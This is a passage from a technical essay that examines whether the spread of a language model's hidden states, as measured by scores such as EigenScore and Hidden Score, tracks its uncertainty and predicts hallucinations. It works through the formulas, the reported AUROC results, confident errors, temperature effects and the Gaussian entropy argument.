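# Why the Spread of a Language Model's Hidden States Might Track Its Uncertainty

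## What the scores measure

Geometric hallucination detection methods look for false statements in text written by a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors. These methods look for signs of error in the vectors instead of checking the text against a reference work. Some of the methods need no training. They measure how widely a set of vectors spreads or how much volume it spans, and flag the answer when the result is large.

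Later work often discusses two scores of this kind. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposed EigenScore, which compares several answers to the same question. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) proposed Hidden Score, which needs only one text. People describe both as measures of spread, but each uses a different set of vectors.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it typically has several thousand coordinates.

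Each layer works by addition. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Sriramanan and colleagues write the update as

$$H_{l+1} = H_l + A_{l+1} + M_{l+1}$$

Here $H_l$ holds the hidden states of all the tokens at layer $l$. The term $A_{l+1}$ comes from attention, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The term $M_{l+1}$ comes from a small network that processes each position separately. Attention in these models can't use later tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. EigenScore therefore uses that vector to represent a complete answer.

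After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

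### Uncertainty and error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements, which models produce when they guess instead of admitting uncertainty. They argue that models guess because training and evaluation reward it. For detection, *D-Score* (2026) uses a broader working definition, under which a text counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one false or unsupported claim. An otherwise accurate biography with one wrong date therefore counts as a hallucination. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, still list hallucination among the most persistent failures of frontier systems.

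A model's uncertainty does not determine whether its answer is wrong, because that also depends on the facts. A model that spreads its probability over four candidate years may happen to output the right one, and a model that has learned an outdated fact may confidently give the same wrong answer every time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, acknowledge such confident errors and say that they usually call for editing the model's knowledge or retraining it on targeted data. The benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) makes a related distinction between accuracy, which counts correct answers, and hallucination rate, which is the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. A model that knows little could therefore still have a low hallucination rate if it abstained often enough.

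Uncertainty can be epistemic, resulting from missing knowledge, or aleatoric, resulting from randomness or ambiguity that more knowledge would not remove. For example, a well-informed model asked to name a river in France may answer "Loire" on one run and "Rhône" on the next, and both answers are right.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about where to look for uncertainty. The obvious place is the model's output probabilities, but Medina and colleagues use "uncertainty" more broadly. In their example, a model confidently produces a four-digit birth year for a person it has not reliably encoded, while its hidden states drift through neighbouring concepts. In this sense, a model can be uncertain even when its output probabilities show no sign of it. If they are right, measuring this hidden uncertainty would be very useful because it would expose some confident errors. Hidden uncertainty is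 also harder to check, because the evidence for it is mostly the score itself and the errors associated with that score.

### One vector per answer, or one vector per token

Researchers measure spread across answers by asking the model the same question several times and keeping one vector from each answer. Chen and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, drawing each token from the five most likely candidates, and keep the last token's hidden state from the middle layer. Comparing the vectors pairwise gives a ten-by-ten table. Wang and colleagues also keep the last token's middle-layer vector from each of ten answers, but they sample at a temperature of 1.0, which lets the answers vary more.

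To measure spread within an answer, researchers keep the vector of every token in a single text. If the prompt and response together come to 60 tokens, the table has 60 rows and 60 columns. Hidden Score includes the prompt's tokens, while Medina and colleagues use only the response's. *D-Score* also uses a single pass over a text, and computes a relative numerical rank, a kind of count of the directions that matter, from the hidden states at one layer.

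These two sets of vectors can have very different spreads. Suppose the model answers "The capital of France is Paris" ten times out of ten. The ten last-token vectors are identical, so the spread across answers is zero. But within each answer, the vectors for "capital", "of" and "Paris" point in different directions because they belong to different words in different positions. Some spread within an answer is unavoidable, even in a true answer with no uncertainty. A detector that measures spread within an answer has to assume that false text has more of it than true text.

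Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Layer by Layer*, which is not about hallucination. They calculate one entropy over the tokens in a single prompt, and another over a collection of prompts after averaging each prompt's token vectors into one vector. They treat these as separate quantities, and connecting them requires extra assumptions about the model and the data.

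Spread within an answer can also be measured on text that the model did not write. In teacher forcing, a researcher feeds a fixed text through a model and records the hidden states. Sriramanan and colleagues do this with text from models whose internals they cannot access, such as GPT-4, by running it through an open model such as Llama-2. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, use it on responses that they wrote from templates with deliberate mistakes. They argue that the model has no way to distinguish these responses from its own output, so the hidden states are a reasonable substitute for those of a natural hallucination. Still, any uncertainty that such a score captures is that of the model that processes the text, which may differ from the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

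### Turning vectors into a number

The scores begin with a Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of vectors in a set. The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. For two vectors of length 1 at angle $\theta$, the Gram matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cos\theta \\ \cos\theta & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues divide the vectors' total squared length among perpendicular directions. In this example they are $1+\cos\theta$, for the direction the two vectors share, and $1-\cos\theta$, for the direction in which they differ. When the cosine is 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, so nearly all the squared length lies along one direction. At a right angle, both eigenvalues equal 1.

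Multiplying the eigenvalues together gives the determinant:

$$\det G = (1+\cos\theta)(1-\cos\theta) = \sin^2\theta$$

The determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two unit vectors span. It is about 0.02 when their cosine is 0.99 and exactly 1 when they are at a right angle. With more vectors, the determinant is the squared volume of the higher-dimensional shape they span. Its logarithm, the log-determinant, is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. Dividing this sum by the number of vectors gives the average log-eigenvalue, which is the core of both EigenScore and Hidden Score. With natural logarithms, the average is −1.96 for the nearly parallel pair and 0 for the perpendicular pair.

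A covariance matrix is different from a Gram matrix, although papers in this area often use the name for both. It holds the variances and covariances of the vectors' coordinates, taken around the mean vector, so its size depends on the number of coordinates. If the mean were not subtracted, it would have the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix, apart from a constant factor, as Skean and colleagues note. Subtracting the mean removes the part that all the vectors share, so the covariance matrix measures only how they differ. For the two unit vectors, the usual sample covariance has a single non-zero eigenvalue, $1-\cos\theta$.

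Effective rank discards size and asks how many directions the vectors use. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix that holds the vectors. These are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues. Scaling them to sum to one gives a set of shares, and the effective rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

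$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank ranges from 1, when all the vectors fall on one line, to the ordinary rank, when the non-zero singular values are equal. The nearly parallel pair has an ordinary rank of 2, the same as the perpendicular pair, but an effective rank of 1.28.

Matrix entropy applies the same recipe to the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ themselves and leaves out the exponential:

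$$q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

It is also called von Neumann entropy. It is 0.03 for the nearly parallel pair and log 2, or 0.69, for the perpendicular pair. Medina and colleagues use a closely related measure called collision entropy, $-\log \sum_i q_i^2$, which is quicker to compute because it does not require the individual eigenvalues. They average it over all the layers and adjust for the length of the response.

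The definitions are easy to confuse. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) computes its effective rank from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, where Roy and Vetterli start from the singular values of the vectors. Eigenvalues are squared singular values, and squaring exaggerates the gap between large and small. Taking the exponential of the matrix entropy gives 1.03 for the nearly parallel pair, against an effective rank of 1.28. Effective rank can never be the smaller of the two. (Skean and colleagues state a theorem with the inequality the other way round, which this pair of vectors contradicts.)

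### What happens when the vectors get longer

If both vectors double in length and the angle between them stays the same, every inner product becomes four times as large, and so does every eigenvalue. The average log-eigenvalue therefore rises by log 4, or 1.39. The shares $p_i$ and $q_i$ don't change, and neither do effective rank and matrix entropy.

| Two vectors | Gram determinant | Average log-eigenvalue | Matrix entropy | Effective rank |
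|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, cosine 0.99 | 0.02 | −1.96 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| Length 1, right angle | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Length 2, cosine 0.99 | 0.32 | −0.57 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| Length 2, angle of 14.5 degrees | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 1.42 |
| Length 2, right angle | 16 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2 |

The second and fourth rows have the same volume, and so the same average log-eigenvalue, even though one pair of vectors is perpendicular and the other is close to parallel. Volume depends on both the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. If a model's hidden states are longer for some texts than for others, a volume-based score will be higher on those texts even if the angles are the same.

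The measures also respond differently to very small eigenvalues. When the cosine between the two unit vectors rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the average log-eigenvalue falls from −1.96 to −3.11, and it would keep falling without limit as the angle approached zero. Matrix entropy falls only from 0.03 to 0.004, and its limit is zero. A log-determinant can therefore change a lot because of directions that account for almost none of the vectors' length.

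### The formulas of EigenScore and Hidden Score

For $K$ sampled answers, Chen and colleagues place the answer vectors side by side in a matrix $Z$ and define

$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad \text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$ and $\alpha$ is 0.001. They call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix. It has one row and one column per answer, however, and the centring matrix $J_d$ works along the coordinates: from each vector it subtracts the average of that vector's own coordinates. It does not subtract the mean answer. $\Sigma$ is really a Gram matrix of slightly adjusted vectors, and the part that all the answers share stays in it as one large eigenvalue.

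The small term $\alpha I$ adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue. Two identical answers would otherwise produce an eigenvalue of zero and a score of minus infinity. With the term, two identical unit vectors score −3.11, ignoring the small adjustment from $J_d$. The term also slightly reduces the effect of length, so doubling the length of both vectors in the nearly parallel pair raises the score by 1.35 instead of 1.39.

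Implementations vary, so the EigenScores reported in two papers can be different quantities. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same data, averages the vectors of all the generated tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. By default it uses the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues use the middle one, and it takes logarithms to base 10. The change of base only rescales the score, but the other two changes mean that the score is computed from different vectors.

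Hidden Score applies the same idea to the tokens of one text. Let $H$ hold the $m$ token vectors of prompt and response at one layer, with singular values $\sigma_i$. Then Sriramanan and colleagues define

$$\text{Hidden Score} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

This formula has no centring and no added constant. Dividing by $m$ removes the explicit dependence on the length of the text. The score still depends on the magnitude of the token vectors, since doubling every vector raises it by log 4.

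### How researchers test a score

The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose three hallucinations score −1.0, −1.6 and −2.2, and two correct answers score −1.3 and −2.5. The hallucination scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score carries information but tends to be higher for correct answers than for hallucinations.

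AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Doubling the length of every hidden state, for example, would leave Hidden Score's AUROC unchanged. But differences in length from one text to the next can reorder the scores and so change the AUROC.

An AUROC is also only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Chen and colleagues mark an answer correct when it overlaps enough with a reference answer, as measured by the word-matching metric ROUGE-L, or when a separate model judges the two similar enough. Sriramanan and colleagues object that an answer can contain several hallucinated words without much effect on its ROUGE-L score, and in their main test they rely on human annotations. Both kinds of label record whether an answer contains errors, not whether the model was uncertain. A high AUROC therefore shows that spread and error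 go together in a given dataset, but not whether uncertainty connects them.

The scores' proponents link greater spread to uncertainty. Chen and colleagues expect most eigenvalues to be close to zero when a model is confident, and larger when it is indecisive. Wang and colleagues read a high effective rank as a sign of uncertainty and confusion, and Medina and colleagues read a flat set of eigenvalues similarly. Yeats and colleagues describe a general pattern in which hallucinations go with larger volumes and a more diffuse representation. But Skean and colleagues take a high matrix entropy within a prompt to mean that the token vectors are more diverse and less redundant, which does not seem like a fault.

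The claim under test is that a larger spread means a less certain model, and so a likelier error.

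## Disagreement among sampled answers as a sign of indecision

The simplest case for reading spread as uncertainty concerns spread across answers. If a model knows the answer to a question, it should give the same answer every time, and if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Chen and colleagues use this idea to justify EigenScore. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge spreads its probability over several answers.
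2. Sampling from the model then produces answers with different meanings.
3. Answers with different meanings have hidden states that lie far apart.
4. A score based on eigenvalues rises with those distances.

These steps lead from missing knowledge to a large spread. Using a large spread to detect missing knowledge only works if other causes of spread are rare. Suppose a model lacks the answer to 30 questions out of 100, and its samples vary widely on 24 of those 30. If they also vary widely on 14 of the 70 questions it can answer, then 38 questions get a high score, and the model lacks the answer to only 63% of them.

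### Experiments with EigenScore

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, which are old and small by current standards. They used questions from CoQA and SQuAD, which come with a passage, and from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which the model has to answer from memory.

They compared EigenScore with several simpler methods. One was perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens in its answer. Another was the average word overlap between the sampled answers, which needs no hidden states at all. The AUROCs for LLaMA-7B were:

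| Questions | Perplexity | Word overlap | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

In these results, the model is wrong more often when its sampled answers disagree. But word overlap between the answers already captures much of this signal, and on TriviaQA the hidden states add almost nothing. EigenScore's lead over word overlap is largest on CoQA and SQuAD, where the model is given a passage. Errors there probably come more from misreading the passage or the question than from missing facts, so "missing knowledge" may be too narrow an explanation for why the answers vary.

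Later studies report lower AUROCs for EigenScore. Wang and colleagues, who sampled at a higher temperature, found averages of 0.75 to 0.77 on three models. In the 2026 benchmark *OpenHalDet*, EigenScore's average on question answering ranges from 0.59 to 0.64 across four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Word overlap scores slightly higher on all four.

It is hard to tell how much of this drop comes from newer models, because the benchmark also uses five samples instead of ten and takes vectors from the last layer, which Chen and colleagues had found to work significantly worse than the middle layers. Its question sets also include multiple-choice tests. The 2026 figure is therefore a fair estimate of how one common implementation performs, but a weak test of the original method.

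EigenScore also describes the model's answers to a question as a whole, not any particular answer. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested a version of it on true and false answers supplied by the benchmarks. The AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.53, close to guessing. This is expected because the samples depend only on the question, so a true and a false answer to the same question get the same score apart from sampling noise. Aiersilan attributes the result to the design of the test, not to the method. Still, a high EigenScore can at most indicate that the model is unreliable on a question, and can't be used to pick the right answer from several candidates.

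### Confident errors

The first step of the argument fails when a model has learned something false. The model then concentrates its probability on the wrong answer, so its samples agree on that answer.

Chen and colleagues give two examples of this problem. When they asked LLaMA-7B what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, every sample was "electors", which is correct. When they asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, every sample was "the detroit red wings", although the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Both questions got an EigenScore of −2.63, far below their hallucination threshold of −1.74.

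The two scores match because ten identical answers give ten identical vectors. Only one eigenvalue is then large, about 5.2 for the hockey question, and the other nine equal the 0.001 that the formula adds. The printed scores use base-10 logarithms, so the average logarithm is (0.72 − 27)/10, or −2.63. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Effective rank, a different measure, has the same limitation. In examples that Wang and colleagues print for Mistral-7B, a correct answer that the model repeated every time ("3%") and a wrong one ("the corrupt") both have an effective rank of 1, the lowest possible value.

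Confident errors limit how well any score of this kind can perform. Suppose a model gives the same answer in every sample on 30% of the questions it gets wrong and 60% of those it gets right. At best, the remaining errors all score higher than every correct answer, while the repeated errors tie with the repeated correct answers and score lower than the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, the AUROC can't exceed 0.79, however informative the hidden states are.

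The method in *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also measures the volume that sampled answers span, but it uses a separate model to convert the answers into vectors. The researchers restrict their claims to mistakes that coincide with high uncertainty, and suggest that confident errors need fact-checking or external knowledge.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, divide hallucinations into "confused" ones, which involve unstable internal reasoning, and "stubborn" ones, in which the hidden states settle too early as they pass through the layers. Their detector, GHOST, mainly targets confused hallucinations and uses early settling as an additional sign. It feeds the output probabilities and measurements of the hidden states into a classifier. If early settling reliably indicates stubborn errors, hidden states can help catch some confident mistakes.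 But the warning sign in that case is too little change between layers, which is almost the opposite of a large spread.

### Clipping extreme activations

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce a model's confidence in its wrong answers. They noticed that the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B produces many extreme activations, meaning unusually large or small values of single coordinates in a hidden state, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Other researchers had clipped activations to reduce overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so Chen and colleagues adapted that technique.

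Their version of clipping keeps a store of 3,000 token vectors. For each coordinate, it finds the limits that cut off the highest and lowest 0.2% of the stored values, and moves any value outside them to the nearest limit. EigenScore takes its vectors from the middle layer, and clipping happens after that layer, so clipping changes the score by changing which answers the model samples.

Clipping helped only slightly, raising AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 for EigenScore in four tests and by up to 0.018 for word overlap, the largest gain for any method. Clipping also makes EigenScore look better against word overlap in the table above, because the EigenScore figures include it and the word overlap figures do not. When both methods use clipping, EigenScore's lead on CoQA falls from 0.056 to 0.038.

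The evidence for the rationale is also thin. Chen and colleagues give four examples. The model averaged 15 and 13 extreme activations on two questions where it repeated one answer, and 2 and 3 on two questions where its answers varied. It got all four questions wrong according to the dataset's labels, so the examples don't show whether it also has many extreme activations when it is confident and right. If it does, clipping would make correct answers less stable too.

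This seems to have happened in one of their three examples of clipping. The question was "who are you in assassin's creed 4", and every sample was "Edward Kenway", the game's main character. The reference answer was "third-person perspective", so the dataset counts the model's answer as wrong. After clipping, the samples included characters from other games in the series, and the score rose from −2.67 to −1.68, just above the threshold. This counted as detecting an error, although the original answer was correct and clipping had made the samples less consistent.

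Another example has a similar problem. Asked for the top five wine-producing states, the model kept answering "California", while the reference answer was "Washington". California is the largest producer, so the answer was incomplete but not fabricated. The third example does show a confident error: the model named Freddie Mercury as the singer on "The Great Gig in the Sky", when it was Clare Torry. Clipping raised that score only from −2.63 to −2.38, still well below the threshold.

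### Spread without ignorance

Samples can also vary when the model knows everything it needs to. Li and colleagues give the example "Who played Spiderman?" Several actors have played the character, so a well-informed model may name a different one on each run. They call this external uncertainty, because it comes from the user's question, and use internal uncertainty for gaps or conflicts in the model's knowledge. Asking the user to clarify can resolve an ambiguous question, but a gap in knowledge requires a search or a better model. Li and colleagues argue that internal uncertainty reveals a model's real limits only after someone has ruled out external uncertainty.

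Ambiguity is difficult to rule out. To detect ambiguous questions, Li and colleagues had a language model write 20 variations of each question and measured the volume that the variations span. On a benchmark of about 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, the method was right 58% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of ambiguous questions found with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for a method that calls every question ambiguous. The other methods they tried did no better, so in practice a detector can't simply filter out the ambiguous questions first.

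Some questions are clear but have several right answers. Wang and colleagues asked Llama-2-13b which genes are involved in patients' responses to the drug warfarin. The reference answer lists twelve. Most of the samples named the same two genes, sometimes in reverse order, and some added a third. The model's answer was correct, and the effective rank of its samples was 2.03. The samples for a question about thyroid hormones, which the model got wrong, had an effective rank of 2.02, so no threshold on effective rank could usefully separate the two cases.

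### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in samples from one model

These examples are cases of aleatoric uncertainty, while a hallucination detector is meant to find epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(h\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[h\mid\theta]\big)$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula treats the parameters as uncertain, since somewhat different values might fit the training data equally well. The first term represents aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains when the parameters stay fixed, averaged over their possible values. The second term represents epistemic uncertainty, the variation in the average result from one set of parameters to another.

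Suppose two models fit the training data equally well, and a question has two possible answers, coded as +1 and −1. If one model always answers +1 and the other always answers −1, the total variance is 1, and all of it is epistemic. If both models choose between the answers at random with equal probability, the total variance is still 1, but all of it is aleatoric.

EigenScore and effective rank use samples from a single model, so they can estimate only the first kind of variation. In the first case above, each model always gives the same answer, so its samples have no spread even though the evidence leaves the question completely open. In the second case, the spread is large. By this definition, sampling one model detects aleatoric uncertainty and misses epistemic uncertainty, which is the opposite of what a hallucination detector should do.

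Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say the formula requires some way of varying the parameters, such as training several copies of the model, and that their analysis is heuristic. They use this analysis to argue that randomness hides epistemic uncertainty within a single answer and that several samples reveal it. But drawing more samples from the same model only improves the estimate of the first term.

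The connection between spread and missing knowledge most likely comes from training. A model that learns to predict text does best by spreading its probability over several continuations when it can't work out what comes next. If it has never learned a person's birth year, it will assign probability to several years, and its samples will vary. This is a good reason to expect the first step of the argument to hold often, and the AUROCs above suggest that it does. However, an ambiguous question also makes the samples vary, and the score doesn't distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

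### The effect of temperature

Disagreement depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. For a one-token answer, sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

Suppose one model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7 and three alternatives 0.1 each, while a less certain model gives its most likely answer 0.4 and three alternatives 0.2 each. The second and third columns below show the chance that two samples from each model differ. The other columns show AUROCs that Wang and colleagues measured on Mistral-7B, averaged over four sets of questions. The last column is for P(False), a method that prompts the model to judge its own answer.

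| Temperature | Samples differ (favourite at 0.7) | Samples differ (favourite at 0.4) | Effective rank | EigenScore | P(False) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

At a temperature of 0.1, both imaginary models nearly always repeat themselves, so their samples look equally confident. At 2.0, both give varied answers and look about equally unsure. They differ greatly only at the middle temperatures, where effective rank and EigenScore also work best. (The effective rank figures use the middle layer. Picking the best of four layer choices raises the figure at temperature 0.5 to 0.78 and leaves the others about the same.) Chen and colleagues found a similar drop in EigenScore's performance at temperatures above 1.

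P(False) changes much less between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and it beats both spread scores at the two extremes. The model therefore probably still has information about its own errors at low temperatures, but the samples no longer show it.

Changing the temperature changes the spread but not the model's parameters, so its knowledge stays the same. The same amount of spread can therefore mean different things at different temperatures. The threshold of −1.74, for example, applies to ten samples from LLaMA-7B at a temperature of 0.5, and a different temperature would require a new threshold. Users of a detector can manage this problem by keeping the settings constant. It is a bigger problem for the claim that spread measures the model's uncertainty, since the same model can look certain or uncertain about the same question depending on the temperature.

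### Different meanings and different wordings

Two answers that say the same thing in different words have different hidden-state vectors, so the hidden states reflect more than meaning. When Wang and colleagues asked Mistral-7B who the temple of Vesta was built for, some samples were "Vesta" and others "the goddess vesta". The effective rank of these answers was 1.71, compared with 1 for identical answers.

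The effect on EigenScore is stronger because of the logarithm. Identical answers to a question have identical vectors, so the number of eigenvalues above the minimum of 0.001 can't exceed the number of different texts among the samples. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the two numbers are equal for every question but one. The exception is the question about wine-producing states, which has more eigenvalues above the minimum than different printed answers, perhaps because the printed answers are incomplete. Ten samples about where the body absorbs iron contain seven different texts, and seven eigenvalues are above the minimum. Texts that differ only in capitalization also count as different, such as "Iraq" and "iraq" in the answers to a question about the first Gulf War, which contain six different texts and have six eigenvalues above the minimum.

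Each new text therefore usually raises one eigenvalue above the minimum. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.1, a typical value in these examples, its base-10 logarithm increases by 2, and the average over ten eigenvalues increases by 0.2. At that rate, four or five new texts are enough to raise a question's score from −2.63 to the threshold of −1.74, whether or not they differ in meaning. The distance between the vectors still matters, but the logarithm reduces its influence, so doubling an eigenvalue adds only 0.03 to the score.

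Two of the printed examples show how this can mislead. When the question was when churches stopped saying mass in Latin, nine of the ten samples gave the year 1969 and one gave 1965. The wording varied from "1969" to a full sentence about the Roman Missal, so there were six different texts, and the EigenScore was −1.59. When the question was who said "have you no sense of decency", five samples named Joseph Welch, four named Joseph McCarthy and one named Stalin. There were only five different texts, and the score was −1.85. The answers were much more divided about the speaker than about the year, yet only the question about the year scored above the threshold. The dataset's reference answer to that question is "from 1967 onwards", so the high score counts as a correct detection, but most of the spread came from differences in wording.

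Vectors built for comparing sentences may represent meaning better. Li and colleagues tested such vectors on 5,000 TriviaQA answers from a small Llama model, half of them wrong. The volume of the vectors for 20 sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for word overlap. This is good evidence that disagreement in meaning is associated with error. It is weaker evidence about hidden states, because the vectors and the answers came from different models.

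## The Gaussian entropy argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that EigenScore represents the entropy of the distribution that the answer vectors come from. Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, so if they are right, a larger spread means more uncertainty by definition. The only open question would then be whether uncertain answers are more often wrong.

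### The entropy of a Gaussian distribution

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is. If the quantity takes separate values with probabilities $p_i$, its Shannon entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and a fair coin has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

The coordinates of a hidden state are real numbers, so Chen and colleagues use differential entropy, which replaces the probabilities with a density $f$ and the sum with an integral:

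$$h(X) = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose $X$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width $w$. Its density is $1/w$ and its differential entropy is $\log w$, which is 0.69 for a width of 2, zero for a width of 1 and −0.69 for a width of one half. Differential entropy can therefore be negative, unlike Shannon entropy, and it goes to minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point.

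A Gaussian (or normal) distribution in $d$ dimensions has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The negative logarithm of its density is

$$-\log f(x) = \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac d2\log 2\pi + \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The entropy is the average of this expression. Only the part that contains $x$ varies, and $(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ is a sum of $d$ squared variables that each average 1. Its average is therefore $d$, which gives

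$$h(X) = \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac d2(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

For a fixed number of dimensions, the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. Chen and colleagues state this formula in their Remark 1 and conclude that EigenScore "represents the differential entropy in the sentence embedding space". The least important difference between EigenScore and the formula is that EigenScore divides the log-determinant by the number of answers instead of by two, which doesn't change the ranking of questions if each gets the same number of answers.

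### Ten answers in thousands of dimensions

The formula uses the covariance matrix of the coordinates. LLaMA-7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so this matrix is 4,096-by-4,096. EigenScore instead uses a ten-by-ten matrix of inner products between answers.

Ten answers are too few to estimate how a distribution spreads in 4,096 dimensions. After subtracting their mean, ten points vary along at most nine directions, so the estimated covariance matrix has at least 4,087 zero eigenvalues and its determinant is zero. The formula then gives an entropy of minus infinity for every question.

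The 0.001 that EigenScore adds to each eigenvalue avoids this result. Let $Y$ hold the $K$ answer vectors, after the small adjustment that $J_d$ makes to each one. The large matrix $YY^\top$ and the small matrix $Y^\top Y$ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the large one has $d-K$ extra zeros. Adding $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue gives

$$\log\det(YY^\top + \alpha I_d) = (d-K)\log\alpha + \log\det(Y^\top Y + \alpha I_K)$$

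The last term is $K$ times EigenScore, and $(d-K)\log\alpha$ is the same for every question, so EigenScore ranks questions in the same order as the regularised log-determinant of the large matrix. This resolves the objection about the size of the matrix, but nearly all of the log-determinant's value comes from the regulariser. For LLaMA-7B, the constant term is 4,086 times log 0.001, or about −28,200. Moving from ten identical answers (a printed score of −2.63) to the hallucination threshold (−1.74) changes the total by only about 20.

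The regulariser has the same effect on the entropy as adding independent Gaussian noise with variance $\alpha/K$, or 0.0001, to every coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the noise has a total variance of 0.41. For comparison, the vector for the repeated answer to the hockey question has a squared length of about 0.52 on the same scale. The entropy is therefore that of the answers with a large amount of noise added, and someone had to choose that amount.

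The choice of $\alpha$ can change which of two questions looks more uncertain. Suppose three answers to one question give eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0, and three answers to another give 1, 0.01 and 0.01. With $\alpha$ = 0.001, the log-determinants are −6.9 and −9.0, so the first question has the higher score. With $\alpha$ = 10⁻¹⁰, they are −23.0 and −9.2, and the order reverses.

A log-determinant is most sensitive to the smallest eigenvalues, so even a tiny added constant can matter. Li and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁰ in their own measure and call it negligible because it is tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue of their matrices. Their observation that exact repeats were rare in their samples is better evidence that the constant did little harm there.

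### The mean answer

EigenScore's centring matrix also doesn't subtract the mean answer vector, which a true covariance matrix requires. For example, suppose two answers both have the vector (2, 0, 1). EigenScore subtracts the average coordinate, 1, which leaves (1, −1, 0) for each answer. The covariance matrix of two identical answers is zero, but EigenScore's matrix has an eigenvalue of 4.

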